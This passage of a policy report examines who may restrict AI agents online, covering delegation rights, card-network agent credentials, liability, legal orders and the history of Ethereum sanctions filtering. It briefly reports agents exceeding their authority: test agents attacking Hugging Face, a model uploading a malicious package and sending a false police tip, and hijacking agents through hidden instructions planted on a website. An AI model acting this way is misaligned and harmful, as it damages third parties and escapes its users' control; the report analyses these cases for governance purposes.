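- safety, for example when an agent tries to buy controlled substances;
- the privacy of third parties;
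- conduct that would be illegal if the user did it, such as insider trading or breaking into a computer;
- exceptionally, the protection of spaces meant for humans, such as support groups.

They reject restrictions that lock in customers' data, protect a company's competitive position or rest on speculative risks. They add that protecting advertising revenue "may also turn out to be" illegitimate. A platform should not use security as a pretext for favouring its own agent over a rival's. But it doesn't have to wait for an incident before imposing restrictions, because findings from safety tests count as evidence if they establish a credible way harm could occur. The 2026 hacking incidents would probably justify some restrictions on agents with similar abilities, but not a ban on every shopping assistant.

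A single restriction can have both good and bad motives. Agents do burden websites, and platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human. But a shop that blocks agents for this reason also protects its advertising and its own assistant. Someone other than the shop would have to apply the proportionality test and check whether limiting the rate of requests would have been enough. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deception if a company promises customers full access. That would expose hidden restrictions, but it wouldn't settle whether an openly declared one is excessive.

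### Who should control the choice

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat the same dispute as a problem in economics. A customer may already search, buy and send messages through an account, but it is unsettled who decides whether the customer must do these things by hand.

The proposed delegation right would let an account holder have an automated proxy use the account's existing privileges. The user would remain the account holder and could revoke the proxy's access at any time. The proxy could do only what the user is already allowed to do. Because the right concerns how someone uses an account, it would include no general permission to scrape data, defeat security checks or demand a new interface.

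In one economic model, a user, an agent developer and a platform each invest before knowing how the gains will be divided. Suppose a user spends weeks setting up an agent to handle orders on a marketplace, and the developer adapts its software to that site. If the marketplace can block the agent at will, it can demand a share of the benefit. The user and developer foresee this and invest too little, which economists call the hold-up problem. Giving the user an unconditional right to delegate reduces this problem, but leaves the developer with too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people.

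Zhang and Xu favour certifying agents that meet standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and request rates. Platforms could no longer refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but uncertified agents would not have this protection. In their simulations, this intermediate arrangement wastes less value than giving either side full control. The simulations use illustrative numbers and do not estimate what would happen on any real platform.

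The best rule also depends on the service. Price comparison mostly benefits the shopper, but an agent in a messaging account reads messages from friends who did not expect software to read them. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. One user's consent does not cover everyone else in the conversation, so the case for a platform's veto is stronger for messaging. Certification also has risks. A certifier can fail to check, as TRUSTe's careless privacy certificates show, and one controlled by a large platform could become another means of shutting out rivals.

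### When an agent acts for no one

Supporters of filtering can accept much of this but argue that neutrality towards people need not mean neutrality towards autonomous software. An online shop that lets anyone browse has not agreed to serve a program that requests every page in a minute. Many rules also work only because people get tired, feel shame and fear punishment.

Supporters of neutral infrastructure argue that blocking a user's agent takes something away from the user. If the problem is speed or volume, they say, the service can limit it for everyone. This argument is convincing for routine errands, but weaker where a service depends on people doing the work themselves. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles,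 because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review articles.

An agent with a user can also do something the user never wanted, as OpenAI's test agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Under both 2026 proposals, such an act loses protection because the agent has exceeded its authority. The service receiving the request can't easily tell when this has happened, because a credential may prove that an agent has a user but not that the user wanted this particular action. Operators would have to rely on outward signs of harm, such as a sudden flood of requests, and would miss quieter misconduct.

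Suppose an owner abandons an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and keeps paying for its server. The agent has no account holder to represent, so Zhang and Xu's delegation right does not apply. Pattison and colleagues say they are not advocating an "unbridled, autonomous agentic-web", and the access they defend depends on a user with authenticated credentials, so their argument does not cover this agent either.

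The older arguments also give the agent little protection. A carrier has no duty without a customer, and free speech would protect the agent's output mainly for the sake of people who want to read it. Under the end-to-end argument, intermediaries will still make mistakes, but that does not give the agent a right to be served. Only the strict Ethereum version of credible neutrality protects the agent completely, because the network processes payments without checking who is behind them.

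The neutral camp's remaining objection is that a service can't reliably exclude ownerless software without asking all its visitors, including people who now browse anonymously, to show that a person is responsible for them. Pattison and colleagues propose that in such cases an agent should be able to prove that someone has authorised it without revealing who. Someone would still have to issue that proof, and whoever controlled the issuer could refuse it to people as well as machines.

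## Middle positions: identity, liability and narrow legal orders

Several proposals reject both general filtering and strict neutrality. One would have agents identify themselves, so that a service knows whom it is dealing with and need not judge each action. Another would leave the services alone and make whoever deploys an agent liable for the harm it does. A third would place filters with the user who sends the agent and the business that receives it. A fourth would let shared services block an agent only under a published legal order that expires and that the affected person can appeal.

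### How an agent credential works in a card payment

Banks already have to verify who their customers are. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Group's enterprise technology arm, thinks banks now need similar answers about software: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Visa and Mastercard have each built a scheme to provide those answers.

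The company that runs the agent first registers with Visa, giving its legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a tax or business number or details of its relationship with a bank that processes card payments. It then develops and certifies its software with test data before it handles real cards, and Visa must approve each move to the next stage. A smaller company can work through an "agent enabler", an intermediary that connects to Visa and holds the Visa identifier on its behalf.

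Next, the cardholder, called Julie in Visa's example, links a card. Her bank confirms her identity, she creates a passkey (a login key tied to her device), and her agent receives a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. Julie asks for shoes, picks a pair and approves the purchase with her passkey. The agent then obtains a payment credential for that amount at that shop. Visa checks the agent's request against Julie's instruction, and later the shop's charge against the credential, so a hijacked agent could not easily send the money elsewhere.

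Spending limits matter more when nobody is present to approve the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets them through signed permissions called mandates. A mandate is "open" while it contains only the user's conditions and "closed" once it covers a particular purchase at a final price, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a list of permitted payees, a range for the amount and a total budget.

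Mastercard developed a related framework with Google that gives shops, card networks and banks evidence of what the user approved. According to its documentation, *Verifiable Intent*, software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the payment happens. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent could buy the wrong shoes without breaking any rule the software enforces.

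Limits on total spending are also difficult to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The agent's fourth purchase takes the total over the limit, although the credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared service where payment firms could record and look up users' instructions. This would make monthly limits enforceable, but it could also create a central record of what people tell their agents to buy.

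The shop still has to recognise the agent when it arrives. Both card networks rely on Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs each web request with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the card network lists in a directory. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare checks requests for a shop. Cloudflare fetches the public key and confirms that the signature is genuine and has not expired (in the paper's example, it lasts an hour). It also rejects any request that reuses a one-time code, so nobody can copy a valid request and send it again. A label in the request shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the shop decides which agents to admit.

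Someone must also be able to withdraw a credential. Julie can cancel her instruction, and Visa can manage the token for as long as it exists. Under *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, cancelling one agent's credential also cancels every credential derived from it, which would stop a banned agent from carrying on through its sub-agents.

Credentials are harder to withdraw without a central issuer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if no provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, no one can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits a single purchase better than an agent that runs for months.

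Even a card network may have fewer chances to intervene as payments get smaller. In Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, the agent pays with vouchers, and sellers later submit the transactions together for settlement. The limit the user set at the start then provides much of the control that separate authorisation provides for an ordinary card payment.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, Ant Group's global payments company, announced on 10 September 2026 that they had begun to make their know-your-agent schemes work together. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three elements: linking every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or organisation, assessing agents against shared security and behaviour requirements, and monitoring their transactions continuously. Each network would still verify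 agents and make decisions itself, so Mastercard would not automatically have to refuse an agent that Visa had refused. But if the networks share warning signs, an agent that one of them distrusts may have trouble transacting through any of the three.

### What a credential does not establish

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity from its reliability. A credential shows who is acting and with what authority, but not whether the agent will do the job well. Claude Mythos 5 could have uploaded its malicious package to PyPI with a valid signature. Identification would have helped more with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the agent had signed its requests and the police site had checked the signatures, the police could have known the same day that an AI model had sent the tip.

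An owner who intends harm can also satisfy every check. Suppose a fraudster tells a registered agent to rent a server for a phishing site. The purchase matches the instruction, fits the budget and carries a genuine signature. Certification might exclude a badly built agent, but this one works correctly.

Credentials also bring risks. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal agent IDs or use them to choose targets. If activity logs leak, attackers can learn which services an agent visits most and plant hidden instructions there. A certificate about an agent's behaviour may also become outdated as the agent continues to operate.

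### Whether the issuer becomes a new chokepoint

The main objection to identity schemes is that whoever issues the credentials gains the power to exclude. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way for shops to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents", and Visa and Mastercard each began with a directory of their own registered agents. Lohe and Allen describe plans for a ready-made Cloudflare rule that would let all these agents past a shop's other bot defences. A shop could then turn away most automated traffic and still sell to registered agents. If most shops did so, an unregistered agent could buy very little online, even though nobody had ordered a ban.

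The companies have commercial reasons to want this position. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that card networks are competing to control the rules for authenticating and authorising agents, as well as to process the payments. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right long-term approach but objects that Cloudflare's design makes the company both "arbiter and on-ramp". Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, raises a similar concern about Cloudflare's planned index of agents it has verified and approved.

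Supporters reply that the technology can be open even if the first versions are not. Cloudflare proposes a registry format that anyone could use to publish a list of agents, and website owners would decide which lists to trust. Visa says its first specifications apply only to its own network and that it will align with open standards bodies. Google and Mastercard have contributed their payment frameworks to the FIDO Alliance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on signed bot traffic in October 2025, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. Under its charter, the group is to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

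These steps make it easier to start a rival registry, but a shop has little reason to import a list it has never heard of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Let's Encrypt as a more encouraging precedent. It automatically issues free certificates for encrypted websites and became almost universal. No equivalent exists for agents, and the paper finds that no single party has the standing or funding to build one. Certifying agents is also harder, because the certifier may have to judge whether a company is genuine and its software safe. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which software can test in seconds.

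Another reply is to do without identification where a service doesn't need it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website separate wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit their requests, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would protect users' privacy and deal with floods of traffic. But it would not help a victim find the person responsible for an agent, and a bank that must know its customers could not rely on it alone.

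### What governments should provide

Alan Chan, who led the earlier work on agent infrastructure, mostly advises against having governments build the systems themselves to guard against abuse by private issuers. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), he argues that companies will build most of what agents need because it makes their products more valuable. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer limited and revocable permissions, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo mistakes. Website operators want useful agents without spam, so they have reason to support identification.

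The only gap Chan finds that clearly requires a government is access to the systems that verify official IDs. A government could, for example, publish a public key that lets a supplier check that an agent's official business ID is genuine. This would cost little in countries that already have digital IDs. It would also give shops some evidence about an agent that no card network had approved, although the government could still refuse to issue the ID.

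Companies have weaker incentives to prevent failures that spread across an economy, since customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. Chan imagines several businesses that manage their stock with agents from the same AI company. An attacker could hijack all of these agents by planting one hidden instruction on a supplier's website. Possible defences include pooling anonymised records from different companies to detect large failures, and "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. State involvement has a precedent in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised circuit breakers for stock trading after the 1987 crash.

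For now, Chan recommends monitoring but no major intervention. Consumer agencies would test whether infrastructure serves users, treats different companies' agents fairly and works with rival systems. Chan found no evidence yet of favouritism, such as a provider secretly exempting some agents from its bot defences. If it appeared, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree standards, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan acknowledges that people might avoid a government-built system for fear of surveillance or censorship.

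This approach avoids giving governments new powers to solve problems that may never arise. However, if a private registry wrongly excludes a user, that user has no remedy until regulators have gathered enough evidence to act. The approach also relies mainly on companies whose incentives Chan considers weak to deal with the first large failure.

### Making the deployer pay

People who favour liability would let victims recover their losses from whoever released or used the agent. Carriers such as banks and delivery networks would not have to predict whether an action was harmful. The cost would fall on companies that can test the agent, limit its tools and see its instructions.

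*Acting with AI* (2026) applies American-style tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, to an agent that arranges appearances at Davos. A general request to arrange meetings or a speaking slot should not authorise the agent to promise a five-figure sum. The user's liability depends on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the agent's methods. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap, a limit on its authority or a confirmation step. The main evidence would be a complete, timestamped log of the user's requests and the agent's actions. The risk of such claims gives companies a reason to install the kinds of limits that Denton would impose by regulation.

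European law is moving partly in this direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI systems. A producer is strictly liable for defects, including those that come from what the system learned after release, so the victim need not prove fault. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect once the claimant has shown damage. However, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

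A victim still has to find someone to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that unless new infrastructure ties each agent to a legal person in real time, no clearly identifiable party will be held responsible for the harm it causes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", special corporate entities for AI agents. A bank could check an agent's signature against the registry within milliseconds and trace who owns the entity. Liability would then depend on an identity system, and whoever ran the registry could become another chokepoint.

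Some harm would go uncompensated even with perfect records. A hobbyist who runs a modified model may have no money, and a criminal abroad may ignore a court judgment. Damages also can't bring back a life or make stolen private messages secret again, so liability protects people from such harms only if it changes the deployer's behaviour beforehand.

The carrier's exemption from liability also has to be secure, or the liability rule could encourage the blocking it was meant to replace. If a court treated a payment service or cloud company as a "tool provider", that company might reject every agent it could not assess, as some banks already reject all customers' agents.

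### Filters at the two ends

Edge filtering follows the end-to-end argument by leaving decisions to the parties who know most about the agent's task. The user can set a budget and list permitted shops in an AP2 mandate. The recipient can decide which agents to serve, and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes manifests that set out a website's rules for agents. If one shop writes a bad rule, the customer can try another, whereas a bad rule at Visa could stop purchases at both.

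Shared services still do much of the enforcement. Visa compares the payment with Julie's instruction, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the shop. Supporters can answer that what matters is who writes the rule and can change it. That difference is real, but it shrinks when people accept the default. Chan warns that default spending limits might be too high, and if thousands of shops turned on the same Cloudflare rule, together they would act much like a central filter.

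Recipients also have their own interests. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer presents the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as a choice between platforms' private rules and open protocols for identifying agents and proving their authority. Letting every recipient set its own rules favours the platforms, unless an outside body applies something like Pattison and colleagues' proportionality test.

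Edge filtering protects third parties least when both sides want the transaction. A fraudster may use an agent to rent a phishing server from a host that ignores complaints. Both may want the rental to go through, and the people who lose their savings have no say in either party's rules. A manifest is also only a request unless the website can enforce it, and a persistent agent may work around it.

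### Blocking only on a legal order

If neither end will stop a harm, the remaining option is to let a shared service act, but only on a published order from a court or regulator. The order would name a particular account, server or blockchain address, not a whole class of agents. This would address the complaint in Protect the Stack that people often cannot discover or challenge the decision that cut them off.

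Publishing the orders lets outsiders count them and see if their grounds expand from fraud to, say, embarrassing journalism. Users who receive notice learn who blocked the agent and why. An appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker correct a mistake. An expiry date, which Buterin also favours, requires the authority to justify an extension.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of this procedure. An authority that orders a host or network service to act against illegal content must give its legal basis and reasons, identify the material and explain how to seek redress. The service must inform the affected user. The Act does not require every order to expire. It was also written for online content, so an order to freeze an agent's payments would need a different law.

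The greatest weakness of legal orders is that they are slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a mismatch between legal processes designed for people and the pace at which agents operate. Few courts could have read an application in the hour or so that Claude's malicious package was on PyPI. One solution would be to let the service suspend an action briefly and require it to lift the suspension unless an authority confirmed it. But the service would again be filtering on its own judgement, and even a short suspension can ruin a time-sensitive purchase or a protest.

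A narrow order is also easy to evade, because an agent can switch to a new blockchain address and leave the named one empty. If the order covers any address the agent might use next, the operator has to decide which addresses qualify, which removes much of the protection that came from naming the target.

A legal order also does not guarantee that the blocking is legitimate, because a government can use proper procedure to suppress its critics. Appeals can expose an unlawful order, but they take time. Many services kept filtering while American courts heard the litigation over Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of payments on Ethereum.

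## How sanctions filtering spread through Ethereum and receded

Tornado Cash users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw the same sum to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which one, so an observer cannot tell who controls the new address. Because Ethereum's records are public, some people use Tornado Cash to keep a salary or a donation private, and thieves use it to hide stolen money. On 8 August 2022 OFAC put it on the US sanctions list. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus.

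Flashbots' *The Cost of Resilience* points out that OFAC had listed people, companies and their blockchain addresses before, but never smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Companies reacted within days. Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* reports that Aave, Uniswap, dYdX and Balancer, which offer lending and trading on Ethereum, blocked the listed addresses from their main websites. Centre, the consortium then behind the stablecoin USDC, blacklisted 38 addresses holding 75,000 USDC.

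On 17 August Flashbots, the research organisation that created MEV-Boost, confirmed that it would comply too. The listing made it illegal for Americans to deal with the addresses, but it left unclear whether an intermediary that passed on a block containing someone else's payment was dealing with them. Relay operators had to decide for themselves, and filtering was the cautious choice.

### Where a relay's filter acts

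On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which requires each validator to lock up a deposit of 32 ether. Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, describe how a block now comes about. Every 12 seconds the network selects one validator at random to propose a block and a committee of others to check it. If the proposer uses MEV-Boost, a payment goes through these steps:

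1. The user signs the payment and broadcasts it to a public waiting area called the mempool, or sends it privately to a builder.
2. Builders choose from the waiting transactions, arrange them into the most profitable block they can, and add a payment to the proposer at the end.
3. Each builder sends its block to one or more relays. A relay checks the block and shows the proposer only the price on offer and a header, a short summary that does not reveal the contents.
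4. The proposer's software compares the offers from all the relays it has connected to and takes the highest. Once the proposer has signed the header, the relay releases the full block.
5. The committee checks that the block obeys Ethereum's rules and votes for it, which validators call attesting.

At step three, a filtering relay rejects any block that includes a transaction with a listed address, so a builder that wants to sell through that relay has to leave such transactions out. The proposer cannot add them back, because it signs the block's header before it sees the contents. The committee cannot reject the block for omitting them, because the block is still valid, though inclusion lists would change that rule.

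Ethereum's designers separated building blocks from proposing them partly to prevent censorship. They reasoned that a government could not force proposers to exclude payments the proposers could not see. In practice, the pressure moved to the relays. Heimbach and colleagues found only eleven relays between September 2022 and March 2023. In that period, transactions from sanctioned addresses were about twice as likely to appear in blocks produced without this separation.

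Proposers took on the filter mostly to earn more. Flashbots' strategy lead, Hasu, published data in September 2022 indicating that validators with MEV-Boost earned 135 per cent more than those without it. Heimbach and colleagues found that on most days, a MEV-Boost proposer at the 25th percentile of profits made more than a proposer at the 75th percentile without it. Flashbots ran the dominant relay, so a validator who installed MEV-Boost for the income usually got the sanctions filter with it.

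Many owners of ether had even less say because they had given their deposits to an exchange or pool that ran validators for them. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum's OFAC-Compliant blocks drop to 47%* lists Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and the pool Lido among those whose validators used filtering relays.

### From 9 to 79 per cent in ten weeks

MEV Watch classes each relay as filtering or neutral and publishes the filtering relays' share, which in its early years it reported as a share of Ethereum's blocks. That share was about 9 per cent just after the switch to proof of stake and 51 per cent in mid-October 2022. It was 63 per cent in late October, according to The Block's *63% of Ethereum transaction blocks are now OFAC-compliant*, and peaked at 79 per cent on 22 November, according to CryptoSlate.

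The rise came from the growth of MEV-Boost, not from more relay operators deciding to filter. According to Heimbach and colleagues, filtering relays already supplied more than 80 per cent of MEV-Boost blocks at the start, and their share of those blocks began to fall in November. MEV-Boost itself produced around 20 per cent of all blocks on the day of the switch and over 85 per cent by 3 November. These figures imply that the filtering relays' share of all blocks started nearer 16 per cent than 9, but climbed just as steeply. The filter spread because it came with a product that validators wanted for other reasons. A filter on AI agents could spread in the same way if a large delivery network or payment company included it in a popular service.

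The policy was also controversial inside Flashbots. The Block reports that Flashbots co-founder Stephane Gosselin left after disagreements with the team about censorship. Outside the company, people disagreed about how serious the problem was. Martin Koppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warned in October that validators who used filtering relays now formed a majority. If they also refused to attest to blocks containing payments that involved sanctioned addresses, their version of the chain would win, and Tornado Cash's users would be shut out entirely.

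Basile Sportif, founder of the Uqbar network, replied that these validators still built on everyone else's blocks, so another validator would soon include a listed payment. He put the risk of censorship at about zero. Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* took a similar view, treating any share below about 99 per cent as no censorship.

Koppelmann's scenario never happened. But Sportif and Blockworks counted only permanent exclusion as censorship, while the technical definition also includes delay. Ethereum's filtering relays were censoring by the technical definition, even though they could not keep a payment out permanently.

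The MEV Watch series is best read as a measure of how much of the network had a filter in place. It counts every block from a filtering relay, including those that would have been identical without the filter, so a share of 79 per cent does not mean that relays refused something in 79 per cent of blocks. Few blocks contained anything to refuse. Heimbach and colleagues found transactions with listed addresses in 3.3 per cent of the blocks from Ultra Sound, a relay without a filter, and in 5.4 per cent of those from Max Profit, which the company bloXroute then ran without one.

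### Why the share fell in 2023

The share of OFAC-compliant blocks was down to 47 per cent on 13 February 2023. By late March it was about 30 per cent, its lowest level since 24 September 2022, according to CoinDesk (2023). The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* records a further fall. Tornado Cash remained on the sanctions list throughout, so a change in the law cannot explain the decline.

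Heimbach and colleagues found a similar trend but a higher level. By their count, filtering relays still supplied slightly more than 45 per cent of MEV-Boost blocks at the end of March 2023. MEV-Boost accounted for roughly nine in ten blocks, so that is about 40 per cent of all blocks, ten percentage points above CoinDesk's figure. The overall trend is more reliable than any single figure.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum OPAC compliant blocks in decline after touching 80%* quotes several explanations that the Ethereum educator sassal.eth gave for the decline at the time: Flashbots had published its code, more neutral relays had opened, relays had begun to accept blocks from outside builders, and validators were using the new min-bid setting.

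Flashbots released its relay's code on 18 August 2022, the day after it confirmed that it would filter. Hasu said the aim was to encourage competition and avoid a single point of failure. The release let rivals copy a working relay and leave out the filter. Ten of the eleven relays that Heimbach and colleagues studied used Flashbots' code.

Still, rival relays took months to attract many users. A relay costs money to run, and Julian Villella, a software engineer, pointed out in October that builders were unlikely to pay for one while Flashbots offered the service free. Hasu called the lack of a neutral relay a month after the switch "a failure of the Ethereum ecosystem". Ultra Sound and Agnostic, a relay run by Gnosis, grew quickly in early 2023. Flashbots' relay supplied more than half of all blocks from November to January, but 23 per cent by the end of March. The Block reports that more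 than 60 per cent of validators eventually used the neutral relays.

Neutral relays also had a commercial advantage. They could accept every block that a filtering relay accepted, plus blocks containing listed payments, so their best offer should have been at least as high. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a later analysis on Flashbots' forum, describes filtering as a handicap on the value of a relay's blocks. The handicap can't have been large, because so few blocks contained a listed payment. The same analysis notes that Ultra Sound was generally considered the fastest relay, so its speed may have won it more business than its neutrality did.

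Min-bid lets a validator set a minimum price for outside blocks. If no builder offers that much, the validator builds its own block from the mempool, without a relay. In support of the feature, Flashbots argued that most blocks are worth little, so a validator could build many of them itself and give up only a small profit. Some validators refused to run MEV-Boost at all, but they gave up more profit.

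Connecting to another relay was much easier. A validator only had to add an address to a configuration file, and the extra competition could raise the validator's income. These explanations all fit the timing, but it's unclear how much each contributed. The retreat was possible because a competitor could enter with free code and without a licence, and customers could switch without losing income. Neither condition holds for banks or card networks, so a filter there would probably be harder to displace.

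The decline in filtering also depended on a few companies. In February 2023 Koppelmann noted that only three relays accounted for 47 per cent of the unfiltered block space, and called for "systemic solutions" instead of relying on such operators.

### Payments that got past the filters

Four of the eleven relays promised to enforce OFAC's list: Flashbots, Blocknative, Eden and bloXroute Regulated. Heimbach and colleagues searched every block from the switch to the end of March 2023 for transfers of ether or major tokens to or from 134 listed addresses. All four relays had let through blocks containing such transfers, including 1,451 from Flashbots (0.21 per cent of its total) and 1,001 from Blocknative (1.8 per cent). These are minimum figures because the search covered only some tokens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: MEV Countermeasures*, also found that services claiming to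 comply with the sanctions did not strictly do so.

The largest gaps came after OFAC updated its list. OFAC added Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots updated its own blocklist on 10 November. OFAC updated its list again on 1 February 2023, but Flashbots' blocklist still did not reflect the change on 1 May. OFAC's changes take effect immediately, but each relay has to copy them into its own software.

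Flashbots' filter was therefore reliable against addresses that had been on the list for some time but weak against new ones. That is a serious weakness in a filter meant to stop stolen money, because a thief can move the money within hours. A three-month lag in removing addresses would have been just as harmful, because the filter would have kept blocking someone the government had already cleared.

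### From relays to builders

A builder can also choose to leave out listed payments before any relay sees the block, so that it can send the same block to every relay. If it includes a listed payment, it must prepare a different version for the filtering relays or lose the chance to sell through them.

In late 2023 and 2024, much of the filtering moved to this earlier step. Toni Wahrstätter, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, estimated in late 2023 that about 72 per cent of MEV-Boost blocks came from builders that left out sanctioned transactions. Only a few firms had to filter for the share to get that high. Heimbach and colleagues had already found that the three largest builders together made more than half of all blocks from November 2022 onwards.

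MEV Watch's figures don't capture this shift because the site classifies relays by their stated policies and does not inspect blocks. A block that a builder has already filtered counts as neutral if it arrives through a neutral relay. The low readings of 2023 may therefore overstate how far filtering receded in the following year. Filtering by builders is also harder for outsiders to detect. Relays usually publish their policies, but a payment may be missing from a builder's block because its fee was too low or it arrived too late.

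Filtering also grew again among relays. When bloXroute applied to supply blocks to Lido's validators, it described its Max Profit relay as having "no filtering" in *Lido on Ethereum*, a forum thread for relay providers. By 2025, bloXroute's *MEV Relay (For Validators)* stated that the Max Profit and Regulated relays applied the same OFAC filter and that the company kept both names only "for legacy reasons". A validator who had chosen Max Profit because it didn't filter, and hadn't checked the documentation since, would have been using a filter without knowing it.

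The measured share of blocks from filtering relays depends heavily on how the Max Profit relay is classified. Rated's *PBS Landscape* lists the blocks each relay supplied over a short period in May 2024. Filtering relays supplied about 49 per cent of the main relays' total if Max Profit is counted as filtering, and about 24 per cent if it isn't. Reclassifying the relay on a particular day could therefore make a chart show filtering doubling overnight, although only one company had changed its policy.

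Some relays began to offer both filtered and unfiltered service. Lido's *MEV Boost Relays*, a list for the companies that run its validators, includes two versions of the Titan relay, one with no filter and one that enforces "all applicable regulations", which could include much more than OFAC's list. Ultra Sound has added a filtering connection alongside its neutral one. Each validator can choose between the two, so a single label for the whole relay no longer describes what its customers receive.

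### The court ruling and the delisting

Six users of Tornado Cash, with funding from the exchange Coinbase, challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A federal district court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision.

The case depended on whether Tornado Cash's programs counted as "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to change the programs that ran its main pools. The judges reasoned that nobody could own these programs, because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) summarises the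 holding as covering immutable smart contracts without admin keys, the credentials that let someone modify a program after its release.

The ruling did not protect programs that someone can still change, or recognise a right to have a payment processed. The judges accepted that criminals' use of Tornado Cash was a real problem, but left it to Congress to update the law. Their reasoning would not protect an AI agent's account with a bank or cloud provider, because the account has an owner and the provider can close it.

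The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after adding it. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that use of the service recovered only partly. People connected with Tornado Cash still faced prosecution. In August 2025 a federal jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

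Filtering relays' share fell steeply in early 2023, well over a year before the appeals court ruled. In late August 2026, seventeen months after the delisting, they still made about 38.7 per cent of deliveries to validators. bloXroute Regulated accounted for 23.8 percentage points of this, Max Profit for 12.6 and Flashbots for 2.3.

This does not show that relays kept blocking Tornado Cash after it became legal to deal with. OFAC's list still contains the addresses of hackers and other sanctioned people, so an operator who promises to enforce it still has a reason to filter. A relay with an up-to-date blocklist should accept the Tornado Cash addresses that used to be on the list, but its label would be the same if the blocklist were out of date. To find out whether any operator failed to lift the old ban, someone would have to look for Tornado Cash payments in the relay's blocks.

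### How to read the 2026 figures

bloXroute has since closed Max Profit, as a notice in *Lido on Ethereum* records. In a later reading on MEV Watch, Regulated made 15.2 per cent of deliveries and Flashbots 1.2 per cent, for a total of 16.4. The fall from 38.7 is partly a result of how the site counts. Removing Max Profit from the August figures, with no other change, would have brought the share to about 30 per cent. If bloXroute had been sending the same blocks through both of its relays, closing one would have reduced the count without making any block less filtered. The rest of the fall came mostly from Regulated's own smaller share.

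Several relays may also deliver the same block to the proposer, because builders send a block to more than one relay. On the day of the later reading, MEV Watch counted 18,288 deliveries of 6,468 blocks, so relays delivered the average block almost three times. According to the methodology page, this double counting cancels out because it affects both the filtering relays' deliveries and the total. That is true only if blocks from filtering relays are duplicated as often as the others, and the site provides no evidence that they are.

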